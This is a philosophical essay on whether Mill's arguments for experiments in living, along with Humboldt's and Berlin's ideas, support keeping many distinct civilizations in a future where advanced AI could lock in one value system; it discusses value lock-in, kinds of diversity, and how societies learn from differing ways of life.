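# Mill's experiments in living and Berlin's value pluralism as reasons to keep many civilizations

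## The question and the terms it needs

The people who control advanced artificial intelligence may be able to decide which values guide human civilization, and everything that grows out of it, for a very long time. They could choose one value system, or many might persist, each with its own civilization. A value system is a set of ends, with some view of their relative importance, by which a person or society lives. A civilization is a large and lasting society that organizes its common life around a value system.

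Two older arguments bear on this choice, though neither philosopher had it in mind. John Stuart Mill argued in 1859 that people should be free to try different ways of life, partly because nobody can tell what a way of life is worth until someone has lived it. Isaiah Berlin argued a century later that there are many real values, that they conflict, and that no single scale ranks them. Readers usually take both arguments as defences of liberty inside one society. Whether either also gives a reason to keep many civilizations, when one could replace all the rest, is a separate question. Answering it requires some distinctions that people often blur when they talk about "diversity".

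### Value lock-in

Societies have always changed their values, often against the wishes of their rulers. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill traces this to limits on what rulers can do. They die, and they cannot determine their successors' values or build institutions that reliably pursue their goals after their death. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do more or less all the mental work people do, might remove these limits.

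MacAskill's main example is a constitution. A dominant power trains an AGI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it, makes every military and police robot answerable to that AGI, and stores copies of the system in several places. It periodically reloads the original to check that later versions have not drifted. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what they meant, whereas today a court has to interpret their text. Rulers might also live indefinitely, or choose the preferences of the beings who come after them. If they chose those preferences, the population would sincerely endorse the regime, and the regime would not need to watch them.

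Such an outcome is usually called value lock-in, a state in which one value system, or a fixed set of them, governs for a very long time with little chance of change. *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, gives the definition MacAskill prefers, which is based on uncertainty about the values powerful actors will hold. Before the lock-in, these actors might end up with any of many different values. Afterwards, all of them hold values from a much smaller set, and it is very unlikely that any will adopt values from outside it. This definition covers rulers who could change their minds but won't. The overview *what is lock in* reports a narrower definition that Riedel had offered earlier, under which values are locked in when there is an AGI "singleton", a single decision-making agency at the highest level of world order, and its values do not change.

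Riedel's narrower definition requires a single decision-maker. The joint definition allows for several powers that permanently keep different values, and MacAskill describes how that could happen. If defending territory continues to take far fewer resources than conquering it, even weak powers could hold what they have, and the initial division of resources might last indefinitely.

Lock-in and uniformity are therefore different. Ten unlike civilizations with impenetrable borders and values that could never change would be diverse but locked in. A single world civilization that kept revising its values would be uniform but still open. Someone who dislikes lock-in because values ought to stay open to correction would object to the ten civilizations but not, on that ground alone, to the single one. Someone who wants many value systems to exist would prefer the ten.

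MacAskill does not claim that lock-in is certain, only that it is likely enough to plan for. The economist Robin Hanson is more doubtful. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, he argues that immortality alone does not make values stable. He observes that firms, cities and nations can last more or less forever and still change their values a great deal, and that software rots even though anyone can copy it without limit. MacAskill later proposed reloading an untouched original of an AI, which would partly answer this objection, but only if people can give an AI exact and lasting goals in the first place, and Hanson doubts that too. He also thinks MacAskill conflated two processes: a power with stable values might take over the world, or long competition with nobody in charge might make the values best at spreading the most common ones.

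AI could reduce the number of value systems that influence the future even without creating a permanent regime. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* lists some ways this could happen: an AI-assisted coup, automation that moves wealth from workers to the owners of capital, or one country's rise to dominance. Each would probably leave fewer value systems among the people who shape the future. This measure of diversity counts only the values of people with power, so it could be very low even in a world of several billion people who disagree about everything, if only a dozen of them had any say.

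### What can be diverse

Diversity is a property of groups. Baum and Owe (2024), in *On the Intrinsic Value of Diversity*, point out that it makes no sense to ask how diverse a single frog or human is (gut microbes aside), but it does make sense to ask how diverse a frog and a human are together. They start from Stirling's definition, which sorts the members of a group into categories. Diversity then increases with variety (the number of categories), balance (how evenly the members are spread across them), and disparity (how much the categories differ).

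Before anyone can say how diverse a future is, they have to say what they are classifying. It could be values, meaning the ends people live for; individuals' ways of life, meaning their work, households, worship and the company they keep; or whole civilizations, each with its own laws, schools and public purposes.

Differences in values and differences in ways of life are easy to confuse because they often go together, but either can occur without the other. A nun and a farmer with six children may hold all the same values and lead lives with almost nothing in common. Two clerks may work the same hours in the same office and live in identical flats, though one works for the honour of his family and the other to pay for cancer research.

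Diversity among civilizations can also vary independently of diversity among individuals. One future might contain a thousand identical civilizations, each tolerant and each with the same two hundred ways of life flourishing within it. Another might contain only ten civilizations, each of which imposes a single, different way of life on all its members.

| | A thousand identical, tolerant civilizations | Ten uniform civilizations, all different |
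|---|---|---|
| Kinds of civilization | 1 | 10 |
| Ways of life in the whole world | 200 | 10 |
| Ways of life open to a person who stays put | 200 | 1 |

Which future is more diverse depends on whether we compare the civilizations or the choices open to individuals. The thousand civilizations offer individuals far more choice, but they are all identical, so there is no variety among them. The ten civilizations differ from one another, but anyone born into one has no choice unless they can leave. The description also leaves open how many value systems the tolerant future contains. Its two hundred ways of life might express two hundred different sets of ends, or they might all be ways of pursuing pleasure.

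The number of kinds is also only part of how diversity is measured. If one of the ten civilizations held nearly all the world's people and resources, and the other nine survived as small reservations, variety would still be ten but balance would be very low. If the ten differed only in their flags and festivals, disparity would be low. Baum and Owe suggest that, other things equal, it is better to save a rodent and a frog than a rodent and a marsupial, because the two mammals are more alike. If that holds for civilizations as well, a few that differ deeply could be worth more for their diversity than a larger number of similar ones.

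A reason to protect one kind of diversity may not be a reason to protect another. If what matters is that individuals can choose among many ways of life, a single tolerant civilization might be enough, and an argument for keeping a second would need another premise.

### Means, parts and ends

A person who says that diversity is valuable may mean that it has instrumental value, which is value as a means to something else. In an example from Baum and Owe, a varied set of tools has instrumental value because it helps someone finish a complicated job. Recent defences of moral diversity are often instrumental. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel describes one, from a draft by Olivia Bailey and Thi Nguyen, in *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity* (2026). When people care intensely about different things, a society can pursue many goals at once, with some people working on curing cancer while others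 help the homeless. And if a few people explore unusual moral ideas, most will go wrong, but occasionally one will find a real advance.

Other things are good for their own sake, meaning that they are valuable as ends, apart from anything they bring about. Philosophers also call this final value, and some distinguish it from intrinsic value, which depends only on what a thing is like in itself. The standard example is Napoleon's hat. People value it as more than a means, but they do so because Napoleon wore it, so it has final value and little or no intrinsic value. Similarly, someone might think an old civilization worth keeping for its own sake because of its history and the generations who made it, but not think the same of a perfect new replica.

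A thing can be valuable as part of a good, a middle case between means and ends. The slow movement of a symphony, for example, is part of what the symphony consists of. Environmental philosophers have often thought of biodiversity this way, as one aspect of the richness of nature. Baum and Owe extend the idea to society, suggesting that perhaps society is good in itself and human diversity is an essential part of it, so that diversity shares in the goodness of the whole. They think this argument has limited force, because the same reasoning would make an assortment of silverware good in itself if formal dining rooms were. Each case needs its own argument, and that argument is about essential parts rather than about diversity. Their objection is a sound warning against generalizing, but it does not rule out the particular case of human diversity. If variety among lives were part of what makes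 a human world good, it would matter very much.

These differences matter in practice because a means can stop being needed, as a trial does once a doctor has a proven cure. If many civilizations are valuable only because they lead to knowledge or peace, the reason to keep them lasts only until something else achieves the same end as well and with fewer drawbacks. A part of a good can't be replaced in this way, because removing it removes some of the good itself. Both a part of a good and something good for its own sake can still be outweighed.

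To tell which kind of value an argument supports, we can set aside everything that diversity is said to produce and ask whether a reason to keep it remains. Suppose people already know whatever the differences between civilizations could have taught them. Suppose also that peace is as secure under one value system as under fifty, and that each person's life goes equally well either way. If no reason remains to keep the fifty, their value was instrumental. If a reason remains but depends on some larger good that includes variety, such as a full human life or a rich common culture, variety is a part of that good. If the reason would hold even without the larger good, variety is good for its own sake.

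The test also requires setting aside the costs of diversity. Many value systems may mean more conflict and more failures to cooperate, and a person who has these in mind during the test will undervalue whatever remains. A similar issue arises with biodiversity. McShane, whom Baum and Owe discuss, imagines a world with so many different kinds of thing that it has hardly any unity left, and concludes that biodiversity can be excessive. Baum and Owe answer that the harm there is instrumental, because the excess damages how the ecosystem works, and so does not bear on whether diversity is good in itself.

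The test resembles one that G. E. Moore proposed in 1903, which was to consider a thing as if it existed quite alone. Baum and Owe build a thought experiment on Moore's version. The test is imprecise because effects are hard to imagine away completely, and a person who has always found variety useful may still feel its usefulness after agreeing to ignore it. Baum and Owe admit that their own intuitions are sometimes unclear and sometimes differ from each other. An argument that explains where the value comes from should therefore count for more than a feeling that something would be missing.

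### Mill and Berlin

John Stuart Mill (1806–73) was a utilitarian: he judged actions and institutions ultimately by the happiness they produce. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Stuart Mill*, his father, an ally of the utilitarian reformer Jeremy Bentham, started him on Greek at three to prepare him to lead the next generation of radicals. At twenty Mill asked himself whether he would be happy if every reform he hoped for came about at once. He realized he would not, and fell into a long depression. Romantic poetry, especially Wordsworth's, helped him recover and convinced him that the philosophy he was raised on contained only one side of the truth. He later lost many friends over his attachment to Harriet Taylor, who was married to another man when they met and became Mill's wife in 1851. In *On Liberty* (1859) he took up a problem he knew at first hand, the pressure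 of custom and opinion on anyone who lives differently. He also held that all real knowledge, including ethics, comes from observation and experience, and his phrase "experiments in living" reflects this view.

Isaiah Berlin (1909–97), a historian of ideas and political philosopher, came from Riga and as a child in Petrograd saw both Russian revolutions of 1917. His family moved to Britain in 1921. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Isaiah Berlin* emphasises the four months he spent in the Soviet Union in 1945–6, when he met the poets Anna Akhmatova and Boris Pasternak, survivors of a persecuted intelligentsia, and came away more firmly opposed to Communism. The problem he faced was ideological fanaticism, the confidence of people who believe they have the one right answer to how everyone should live. He resisted the same habit of mind in philosophy, where he called the assumption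 that everything reduces to a single substance or type the "Ionian fallacy". In ethics he rejected any single standard for all values, including happiness, the standard Mill had inherited. Most of his best-known work, from *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958) onwards, is about ideas and the people who held them, so his examples are more often whole outlooks and cultures than individuals trying out a new way to live.

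## Mill on variety as a condition of individual development

The third chapter of Mill's *On Liberty* is about individuality, by which he means the development of a person's character and capacities through their own choices. He tells readers who don't want liberty for themselves that they might learn something from people who use it, though he thinks only a few people's experiments would improve on established practice. His main argument, which has four steps, is about the people who make the choices.

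Mill's argument begins with the claim that a good human life includes developing one's capacities. He imagines machines in human form that could build houses, grow corn, fight battles, try court cases and even say prayers. He thinks replacing even the people of his own day with these machines would be a considerable loss, though he calls those people starved specimens of what human beings could become. Since the machines would do all the work, the loss must lie in what the people are.

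Mill claims that choosing exercises a person's mental and moral powers and that imitation does not. He compares these powers to muscles, which improve only with use. People who plan their own lives have to observe, foresee, gather materials for a decision, decide, and then have the self-control to keep to the decision, while people who let the world choose for them need only the ability to copy. Mill thinks the young should study what earlier generations learned, and he counts a custom as some evidence of what has worked. But he adds that the experience behind a custom may be narrow, that people may have misread it, or that it may hold for most people but not for a particular person. People who follow a custom merely because it is the custom do not develop these powers by doing so, even when the custom is good and suits them.

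People also differ in what helps them grow. Mill compares finding a suitable life to finding a coat that fits, which requires having one made to measure or choosing from a whole warehouse, and he doubts that a life is easier to fit. He thinks differences of taste are reason enough not to shape everyone on one model, but that people also need different conditions to develop, as plants need different climates. In his view, a way of life that keeps one person's faculties in good order can crush another's inner life.

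Mill concludes that a society needs several ways of life open to its members, within the limits set by the rights of others. Otherwise many people will be less happy than they could be and will never develop fully.

Mill needs both the claim about choice and the claim about human differences to show that people should choose for themselves and that their lives will then vary. If people differed but gained nothing from choosing, a sufficiently wise official could assign each of them a fitting life. If they gained from choosing but were all alike, they would need options but might all pick the same one.

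### Humboldt's two conditions

Mill took much of this from Wilhelm von Humboldt, a Prussian statesman and linguist who helped found the University of Berlin. Humboldt wrote *The Limits of State Action* as a young man in 1791–2 but did not publish it in full because he expected trouble with the Prussian censors, according to the book's *Editor's Introduction* (1969). Joseph Coulthard's English translation appeared in 1854, five years before *On Liberty*.

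In *Of the Individual Man*, the second chapter of his book, Humboldt holds that the true end of man is the fullest and most harmonious development of his powers. This requires freedom and "a variety of situations". Even the freest person develops less when everyone's position is the same. A young woman in a town where every household keeps a shop may be under no restraint and still have little chance to become anything but a shopkeeper. Humboldt thought freedom and variety were almost the same condition, since freedom regularly produces variety and uniform surroundings can oppress people without restraining them directly. But Raico points out in *Raico on Wilhelm von Humboldt* that the two are logically distinct.

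Humboldt also explains why a person should want other people's lives to differ from their own. Each of us can act with only one force at a time, so at any stage of life we show only one of the human perfections. Close association with others makes up for this by letting each person take in something of what the others have become. This works only if they remain independent of one another and are similar enough to understand each other but different enough to find something in each other to admire and acquire. His chief example is the union of the sexes.

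The assumption that each person has a distinct nature to unfold was fairly new when Mill wrote. Aksiuto (2016), in *Ile pluralizmu w liberalizmie* ("How much pluralism in liberalism?"), places Mill in a shift that began at the end of the eighteenth century. Before then, most thinkers had supposed that individuals realized one general pattern of humanity more or less well. The Romantics believed that each individual had their own potential.

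Humboldt and Mill both thought variety was declining. Humboldt blamed the clearing of forests and the growing contact between peoples, though he allowed that a richer intellectual and moral variety had replaced what was lost. Mill, who was less consoled, wrote that people of different ranks, trades and neighbourhoods in England had once lived in different worlds but now read the same things, went to the same places and had the same hopes. He attributed this to wider education, better communications, commerce, political equality and, above all, the power of public opinion.

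### How a utilitarian can say this

Humboldt did not have to reconcile his ideal with utilitarianism because, as Doering (2015) notes in *Philosopher of Freedom*, he did not build his arguments on it. Mill does have to, since he gives up any appeal to abstract rights and treats utility as the final test in ethics. He can still defend individuality because he understands utility broadly, as resting on "the permanent interests of man as a progressive being".

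The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mill's Moral and Political Philosophy* describes a progressive being as one that can judge whether its desires are appropriate and regulate its actions accordingly. Human beings have a lasting interest in using this capacity, whatever they want at the moment. A utilitarian who accepts this can count the loss of choice as a loss of utility, even among comfortable people who do not miss having choices.

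Scholars disagree about whether individuality is a means to happiness or part of it. On the perfectionist reading, which the same entry favours, happiness consists in exercising one's higher capacities, so choosing one's own life is part of being happy. On the hedonist reading, happiness is pleasure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's general entry on Mill defends the hedonist reading, citing his statement that all desirable things are desirable for the pleasure in them or as means to pleasure.

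Even on a hedonist view, something a person first wants as a means can become part of their happiness. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mill's Moral and Political Philosophy* recounts Mill's example of the miser, who first wants money for what it buys and comes to want it for itself. Mill thinks people can come to love virtue in the same way. They could also come to love running their own lives, but on this account, running their own lives would be part of happiness only for those who had come to love it.

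The two readings lead to different judgments of a contented conformist, someone who has followed other people's advice into a good life and feels no lack. On the hedonist reading, he is worse off only if an independent life would have given him more or better pleasure. On the perfectionist reading, he lacks part of happiness whether or not he would have enjoyed having it. Mill's words fit the perfectionist reading better. He calls individuality a principal ingredient of happiness and complains that most people see no "intrinsic worth" in spontaneity. He also grants that a mere imitator might stay on a good path and out of harm's way, but asks what such a person would be worth as a human being.

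On either reading, the part of happiness in question is a person's own development. Variety in the surrounding society is a condition of it.

### An example with two types of people

Suppose a society has 100 people of type A, 100 of type B, and two possible ways of life, X and Y. X gives each A 10 units of well-being and each B only 4. Y does the reverse. If a government imposes X on everyone, total well-being is 1,400. If each person chooses, everyone gets 10 and the total is 2,000. But two other arrangements also reach 2,000.

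| Arrangement | Ways of life in use | Total well-being |
|---|---|---|
| The government imposes X on everyone | 1 | 1,400 |
| An official assigns X to the As and Y to the Bs | 2 | 2,000 |
| Each person chooses | 2 | 2,000 |
| The government remakes everyone as type A and allows only X | 1 | 2,000 |

Mill objects to the official that people whose lives are chosen for them do not exercise their faculties, and the totals leave this out. He has more difficulty ruling out remaking everyone, because he cannot reply that human types are fixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that he believed upbringing wholly determines character. He used this belief against people who claimed that women had a different nature from men. A government that controlled upbringing could presumably produce a generation of As.

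Mill's liberty principle protects the adults because it lets society use force against a competent adult only to prevent harm to others, and the Bs harm nobody by being Bs. Riley (2024), in *Resolving Mill's Absolutism Problem*, argues that Mill also valued the liberty to choose in itself, so an outcome without it is worse even if every other consequence is the same. Riley also interprets Mill's general happiness as the happiness of each person taken separately, not a sum to be maximized, and says it increases only if someone gains and nobody loses. Replacing free choice with imposed X fails this test because every B drops from 10 to 4. Replacing it with remaking leaves everyone at 10, so no gain offsets the lost liberty.

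But the liberty principle does not cover young children, as Riley notes. A government could leave every adult alone and still raise the next generation as As. Mill would appeal here to his idea of character. He says people have a character only if their desires express their own nature as their own culture has developed it. Otherwise they have no more character than a steam engine. He compares people whom society has cramped into one shape to trees that gardeners have clipped into the figures of animals. This comparison fits a child who would otherwise have grown into a B. But if a child was always going to be an A, perhaps because someone chose the child's dispositions before birth, then raising the child as an A does not prevent any other growth.

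Mill could also object that a society which allows only X leaves its members nothing to choose. The government might respond by keeping Y legal, so that all 200 As could consider both ways of life and freely pick X. Mill would answer that Y would not remain a real option for long if nobody lived that way. He writes that people who have stopped seeing diversity soon become unable to imagine it, and come to regard any departure from the common type as monstrous.

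Humboldt's point about association strengthens the case for keeping the Bs. If every person gained one unit from living among people of the other type, free choice would yield 2,200 units, while remaking the Bs would yield 2,000. This is the best reason in Mill and Humboldt for preserving both types, but the gain might disappear if As could learn enough about other lives from books, or if the As themselves were varied enough.

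The arithmetic can also favour remaking people. If the government could create a type C that got 12 from X, a population of 200 Cs would reach 2,400. Mill would object if the Cs were passive, because he attacks conformity for producing weak feelings, weak energies and withered capacities. His objection would be much weaker if they were vigorous, reflective people who ran their own lives and happened to be alike. His argument rules out forcing living adults to conform, and it counts heavily against raising children to want only what is customary. The only comparable reason it gives against a population that was alike from the start is that its members would lack living examples of anything else.

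### From individuals to peoples

The argument so far requires only one tolerant civilization, which could have a single value system. As Aksiuto says, Mill was not a value pluralist, and X and Y could both be routes to happiness. A world civilization organized around Mill's own values could therefore satisfy the argument.

Mill extends his argument for variety to whole nations when he turns to history. He asks why Europe kept improving, and credits Europeans' "remarkable diversity of character and culture" rather than any original superiority. Individuals, classes and nations took many paths, each of which led to something valuable. They were intolerant and would gladly have forced everyone else onto their own path, but they rarely succeeded for long, and in time each accepted the good the others had to offer.

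Mill uses China as a warning. He grants that it had unusually good customs, partly the work of real sages, and an excellent system for impressing the best available wisdom on every mind and giving power to those who had learned most of it. Yet he says the Chinese had been stationary for thousands of years, when one would expect such a people to lead the world. He feared that public opinion was doing to Europe, without any organization, what Chinese education and government had done deliberately.

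This is the closest Mill comes to considering a lasting agreement on one set of values. He claims that even a society with good values can stagnate if it teaches everyone the same wise maxims too successfully.

Mill's history is weak, however. Aksiuto writes that his explanation of Eastern decline and Western success now looks naive and invites justified doubt. Mill infers that Eastern nations "must once have had originality", since they did not begin with cities and arts, and that they stopped advancing when they lost it. He offers no independent evidence of when individuality was present or absent, so his argument is circular. He also compares whole continents that differed in many other ways, such as geography, trade and war, without trying to separate the causes. And China was still changing during the centuries he dismisses as stationary, when it adopted Buddhism and developed printing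 and paper money.

Even if Mill were right about Europe, his explanation would favour only some kinds of diversity. The European nations were in constant contact, and they improved by borrowing from one another. Ten civilizations behind impenetrable borders would lose this benefit, and if their values could never change, they could not use what they learned even if the borders were open. Humboldt's condition that people be different enough to admire one another but similar enough to understand one another suggests the same limit.

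It is also unclear whether the separate centres have to be nations. Mill writes that where there is liberty, there are as many possible centres of improvement as there are individuals. But a single free society might not protect unpopular opinions. Mill observes that as distinct ranks disappear, so does any power with an interest in sheltering opinions that the majority dislikes. One could argue from this, though Mill does not, that a separate civilization is useful as a refuge for ways of life that have lost support elsewhere.

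Mill's remarks on small nations weigh against keeping many civilizations. In *Considerations on Representative Government*, he claims that a Breton, or a Basque of French Navarre, is better off joining the French nation on equal terms than left "to sulk on his own rocks", a half-savage relic with no part in the general movement of the world. He says the same of the Welsh and the Scottish Highlanders within Britain. He treats it as obstinacy when rival nationalities of similar strength revive old customs and declining languages to deepen their separation.

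Mill thinks variety survives such mixing. He writes that it benefits humanity not by "extinguishing types", since enough examples of each are sure to remain, but by softening the extremes and filling the gaps between them. In his view, a blended people would inherit the strengths of all its ancestors. In Stirling's terms, blending reduces disparity and perhaps adds intermediate kinds. But Mill gives no reason to expect that enough examples of each type will remain, and *On Liberty* gives reasons to doubt it. There he describes assimilation as a process that grows stronger over time and leaves people unable to imagine anything different.

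Mill does not welcome every absorption. He calls Macedonia's absorption of Greece one of the greatest misfortunes in history, and says that Russia's absorption of any of the principal countries of Europe would be a similar misfortune. He objects because a less civilized power overwhelms a more civilized people in these cases, and does not suggest that Greece had a claim to survive simply because it was different. His ranking of peoples also limits who can claim liberty. In *Individual Freedom*, a reprint from the opening chapter of *On Liberty*, he sets aside "backward states of society" and allows a despot to rule "barbarians" if the aim is their improvement and the means achieve it.

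Mill does want most nationalities to have their own governments, but for political reasons. He thinks people should be able to decide whom they associate with, and that free institutions can hardly work in a country whose peoples lack fellow-feeling and do not share a language. If two nations came to feel like one and were willing to merge, neither would be a reason to keep them apart.

The passages on Europe and on the Bretons are consistent if Mill cared about distinct peoples for what they offered to individuals and to progress. European nations gave one another ideas and examples, whereas a Breton village, as he saw it, gave the world very little and kept its members from a wider range of lives. He underestimated what the Bretons had to lose, and he assumed without argument that France would give them more than it took away. Mill valued open choices within a people, and he valued distinct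 peoples only so far as they widened those choices, protected free government or kept improvement going.

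## Mill's experiments in living as a way to learn how to live

Mill's argument about self-development would hold even if everyone already knew which ways of life were good. He has another argument for people who doubt that anyone knows. He wants people to try different ways of life to find out in practice what each is worth, and he wants wide scope for unusual practices so that it becomes clear in time which should become customs. He reasons the same way about free speech. People make mistakes, and most of their truths are half-truths, so they do better when rival opinions can compete. Every way of life rests on opinions about what is worth having, and those may also be wrong. Since Mill thinks all real knowledge comes from experience, somebody has to live by these opinions to test them.

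Imagining a way of life is easier than living it, but *Moral Experiments* (Popper and Hänni, 2023) gives some reasons to think it is not an adequate substitute. People have less reason to get the answer right in an imaginary case, because they can stop thinking about it and nobody will have died. They also seem to choose differently when they think a case is real. In one study the paper cites, participants who believed they could give one mouse an electric shock to spare five others were more likely to do so than people who only imagined the choice. But studies of this kind are small, and a difference between real and imagined choices does not show that the real ones are wiser.

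In a more useful example of theirs, your friend Alice asks how she looks in an unfortunate new dress, and you tell her the truth. She reacts exactly as you predicted, a little hurt but grateful, yet you come away thinking you should be honest more often. You changed your mind about what is right even though you had foreseen everything that happened. If ways of life are like this, you might predict everything that would happen in one and still not know whether it is good.

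### One life as a test

It is less obvious what could count as evidence against a conception of the good (a view of what makes a life go well) than against a hypothesis in chemistry. In *John Stuart Mill and Experiments in Living*, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (1991) finds an answer in Mill's own life. Mill's father had trained him in Bentham's theory, on which the good is pleasure and pleasures differ only in amount. Anderson treats this upbringing as an experiment and Mill's breakdown as evidence against the theory.

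Mill writes in his *Autobiography* that his teachers believed all moral feelings come from association, so a good education attaches pleasure to whatever benefits humanity and pain to whatever harms it. By the age of twenty he had a great cause, fellow reformers for company and steady progress to enjoy. When the breakdown came, he still agreed that caring about mankind was one of the surest sources of happiness, but knowing this did not give him the feeling. He compared himself to a well-equipped ship with a rudder but no sail. He blamed the habit of analysis, which he had also acquired through his education. By learning to separate ideas that were only accidentally connected, he had dissolved the artificial links between his own pleasure and the general good.

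His first relief came some months later, when he wept over a passage in the memoirs of the French writer Marmontel in which a boy whose father has just died resolves to take his place in the family. In 1828 he read Wordsworth and found a pleasure that had no connection with struggle or imperfection. This mattered because he had begun to fear that people would stop enjoying life once reformers had removed every hardship, in which case the flaw was in human life and not only in his own. He concluded that people need to cultivate their feelings as well as their intellects, and that they find happiness only when they aim at something else.

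*On Robert Owen and the History of Experiments in Living* (Eric Schliesser, 2024) quotes Anderson's two-part standard for a conception of the good. The conception must give a person a way of understanding herself that she finds "personally compelling", and it must explain and resolve her predicament, including why she fell into a crisis and why she recovered. Bentham's theory failed this test because it could not explain why the young Mill felt nothing when he had every ingredient of happiness, and its only remedy was more pleasures, which he could no longer enjoy. A view that ranks some goods above others, and gives a high place to beauty and nobility, made better sense of both his collapse and his recovery through poetry.

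This evidence is partly first-person, because an outsider would have missed it. Throughout the worst winter, Mill kept up his usual work by force of habit, and even wrote and delivered speeches at his debating society. He thought he had no friend who would understand his condition. Anyone who judged his father's experiment by its output would have called it a success. Only Mill could report that it had failed and tell whether a rival view made sense of what had happened to him. Once he had written it down, other people could compare it with their own lives, and he came to believe that many had gone through something similar.

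By ordinary standards it was still a poor experiment. It had one subject and no comparison, and Mill's depression had begun to lift before he found Wordsworth, so time alone may explain part of his recovery. It is also hard to say what the experiment refuted. Mill never gave up the conviction that happiness is the end of life, so a loyal Benthamite could keep the theory and blame James Mill's teaching methods. And when Mill persuaded his friend Roebuck, a man of action, to read Wordsworth, Roebuck seemed to admire the poems at first but remained devoted to Byron, who had only made Mill feel worse. Anderson's standard can accommodate some of these doubts, because it favors the conception that makes the most sense of a person's life and does not require a single decisive refutation. But it also means that the best conception may differ from one person to another.

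A deeper problem is that a more thorough education might have hidden the flaws in Bentham's theory. In his account of his own education, Mill says that artificial associations could survive if teachers made them practically unbreakable before the pupil learned to analyse. If his father had made them so, Mill might never have broken down, and nobody would have had this evidence against the theory.

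### Experiments by whole communities

In *Expanding the justificatory framework of Mill's experiments in living*, Ryan Muldoon (2015) focuses more on what a society learns than on one person's self-understanding. On his reading, experiments in living drive social progress. They can reveal better arrangements and show why some existing ones work so well. Large experiments test rules for dealing with one another as well as conceptions of the good, because the participants are living together in a new way.

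Muldoon uses this to criticize theories of public reason, which justify a political order by reasons that all citizens can share. He thinks the justification should come from people's ability to reject the consensus and try something else. This process never ends, because a society stays justified only while rival views can keep competing. He even takes Mill to hold that the justification is stronger when fewer people share the same conception of the good. That seems too strong, because people also converge when the evidence is good. Nearly all doctors agree that the smallpox vaccine works, and their agreement does not weaken the case for it. It is more plausible that agreement supports a view only if people could have rejected that view and had seen what happened to those who did.

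Schliesser finds an earlier collective experiment at New Lanark, the Scottish mill village that Robert Owen (1771–1858) managed before he became a famous socialist. Owen's father-in-law had already tried to improve the workers' lives, but Owen called that attempt "very partial", apparently because it left much of their environment uncontrolled. Owen set out to arrange all of it, including housing, schooling and rules of conduct. He had children educated before they started work, expecting this to make them more productive and lengthen their working lives. The village was very profitable. Owen insisted that he was testing principles, not just running a successful village, and he declared these principles valid for all times and all people.

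New Lanark could not support such a broad conclusion. Schliesser points out that Owen did not publish his methods or data. Owen had also designed his principles for the working poor in a society whose hierarchy he still accepted. The school taught children those principles from a very early age. If they grew up to approve of New Lanark, their approval was weak evidence, for the same reason that a more successful version of Mill's education would have been. Owen wanted the government to apply his system to the whole country from above. Schliesser suggests that *On Liberty* can be read partly as an attack on this spirit, and notes that Owen later turned to small communities that people organized from below.

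In *Chapters on Socialism*, Mill thought that villages of two to four thousand people who owned their farms and workshops in common were entirely practicable and deserved a fair trial. If they lasted and prospered, he expected others to copy them. He was scathing about revolutionaries who wanted to put a whole nation's economy under central control all at once, on the basis of an opinion that no experiment had confirmed. But he also recognized that the first villagers would be unusually committed, so what worked for them might fail among average people.

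### What an experiment needs in order to teach anyone

A community can thrive or collapse without anyone else learning from it. Others can learn only if communities live in really different ways, people can leave them, and outsiders can see the results. Outsiders also need some shared way to judge those results and the freedom to copy what worked.

Variation is the easiest of these to overestimate. Fifty villages on Owen's plan would be one trial repeated fifty times. Even fifty different plans might share the same mistakes if one founder designed them all.

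The fact that people stay in a society is informative only if they are free to leave. That freedom also means some people will have lived in more than one society. In *Utilitarianism*, Mill says that the people who can judge which of two pleasures is better are those who have experienced both. Someone who has moved from one society to another comes closest to meeting that standard for whole ways of life. A person who has known only one can report that it feels satisfactory but not how it compares with others.

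It is harder to say how people with different values could judge a result together. Owen could call New Lanark a success because its workers were orderly and productive, and Mill could call it a failure for much the same reason. Anderson (2023), in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, proposes judging the process by which a society changed its norms. If people changed them because they had discovered something or corrected a bias, an observer has a reason to think the change was progress without first assuming that the new norms are right. Her example is the abolition of slavery. This approach helps when two sides agree on what counts as bias or discovery, but it does not help much with a society that regards open inquiry as a corruption.

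Copying another way of life has to be voluntary. Mill says that an exceptional person can claim only "freedom to point out the way". Forcing people to follow would also destroy evidence, because nobody could then tell whether they preferred the new life to their old one.

Civilizations that are far apart, or closed to outsiders, meet these conditions unevenly.

| What the experiment needs | Far apart, but able to exchange signals | Closed to outsiders |
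|---|---|---|
| Real variation | Likely if the founders differed, since distance slows imitation | Likely if the founders differed, since outside influence is absent |
| People able to leave | Very few, and the journey might outlast a life | None |
| Results others can see | Late, and mostly what the senders choose to report | None, or only what the rulers release |
| A shared way to judge | Possible, but observers could hardly question witnesses | Impossible to apply without results |
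| Freedom to copy | Yes, if the receivers can change their values | Only if outside news gets in and values can change |

If two civilizations are a thousand light-years apart, an answer to a question takes two thousand years to come back. By then the civilization that replied may have abandoned the way of life it described. The observers could still learn a great deal from historical records, as we do from Rome, but they could not send someone to find out what a citizen had left unsaid. Mill's breakdown shows how much such records could leave out, since he kept working competently through his worst winter.

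Secrecy hinders learning between civilizations more than distance does. A distant civilization can still warn others by publishing its failures, but outsiders learn nothing from a closed one, even if it is nearby. Its own members might learn from their history if they can change course, but they would have no living alternatives to compare it with. The argument from learning therefore supports having varied and open civilizations, but gives very little reason to preserve a closed one merely because it is different.

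### The best of several attempts

A simple calculation shows roughly how much variety this kind of learning requires. Suppose every way of life has a fixed worth between 0 and 1. Before anyone tries it, all values in that range are equally likely, and the worth of one gives no information about the worth of another. People try n ways of life, learn the worth of each, and adopt the best.

The chance that any one of them is worth less than some number x is x, so the chance that all n are worth less than x is xⁿ. The expected worth of the best is therefore n/(n+1). If n points are placed at random on a line from 0 to 1, they divide it into n+1 gaps that are equal on average, and the highest point lies one gap from the top.

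| Ways of life tried | Expected worth of the best | Gain from trying one more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.009 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.0001 |

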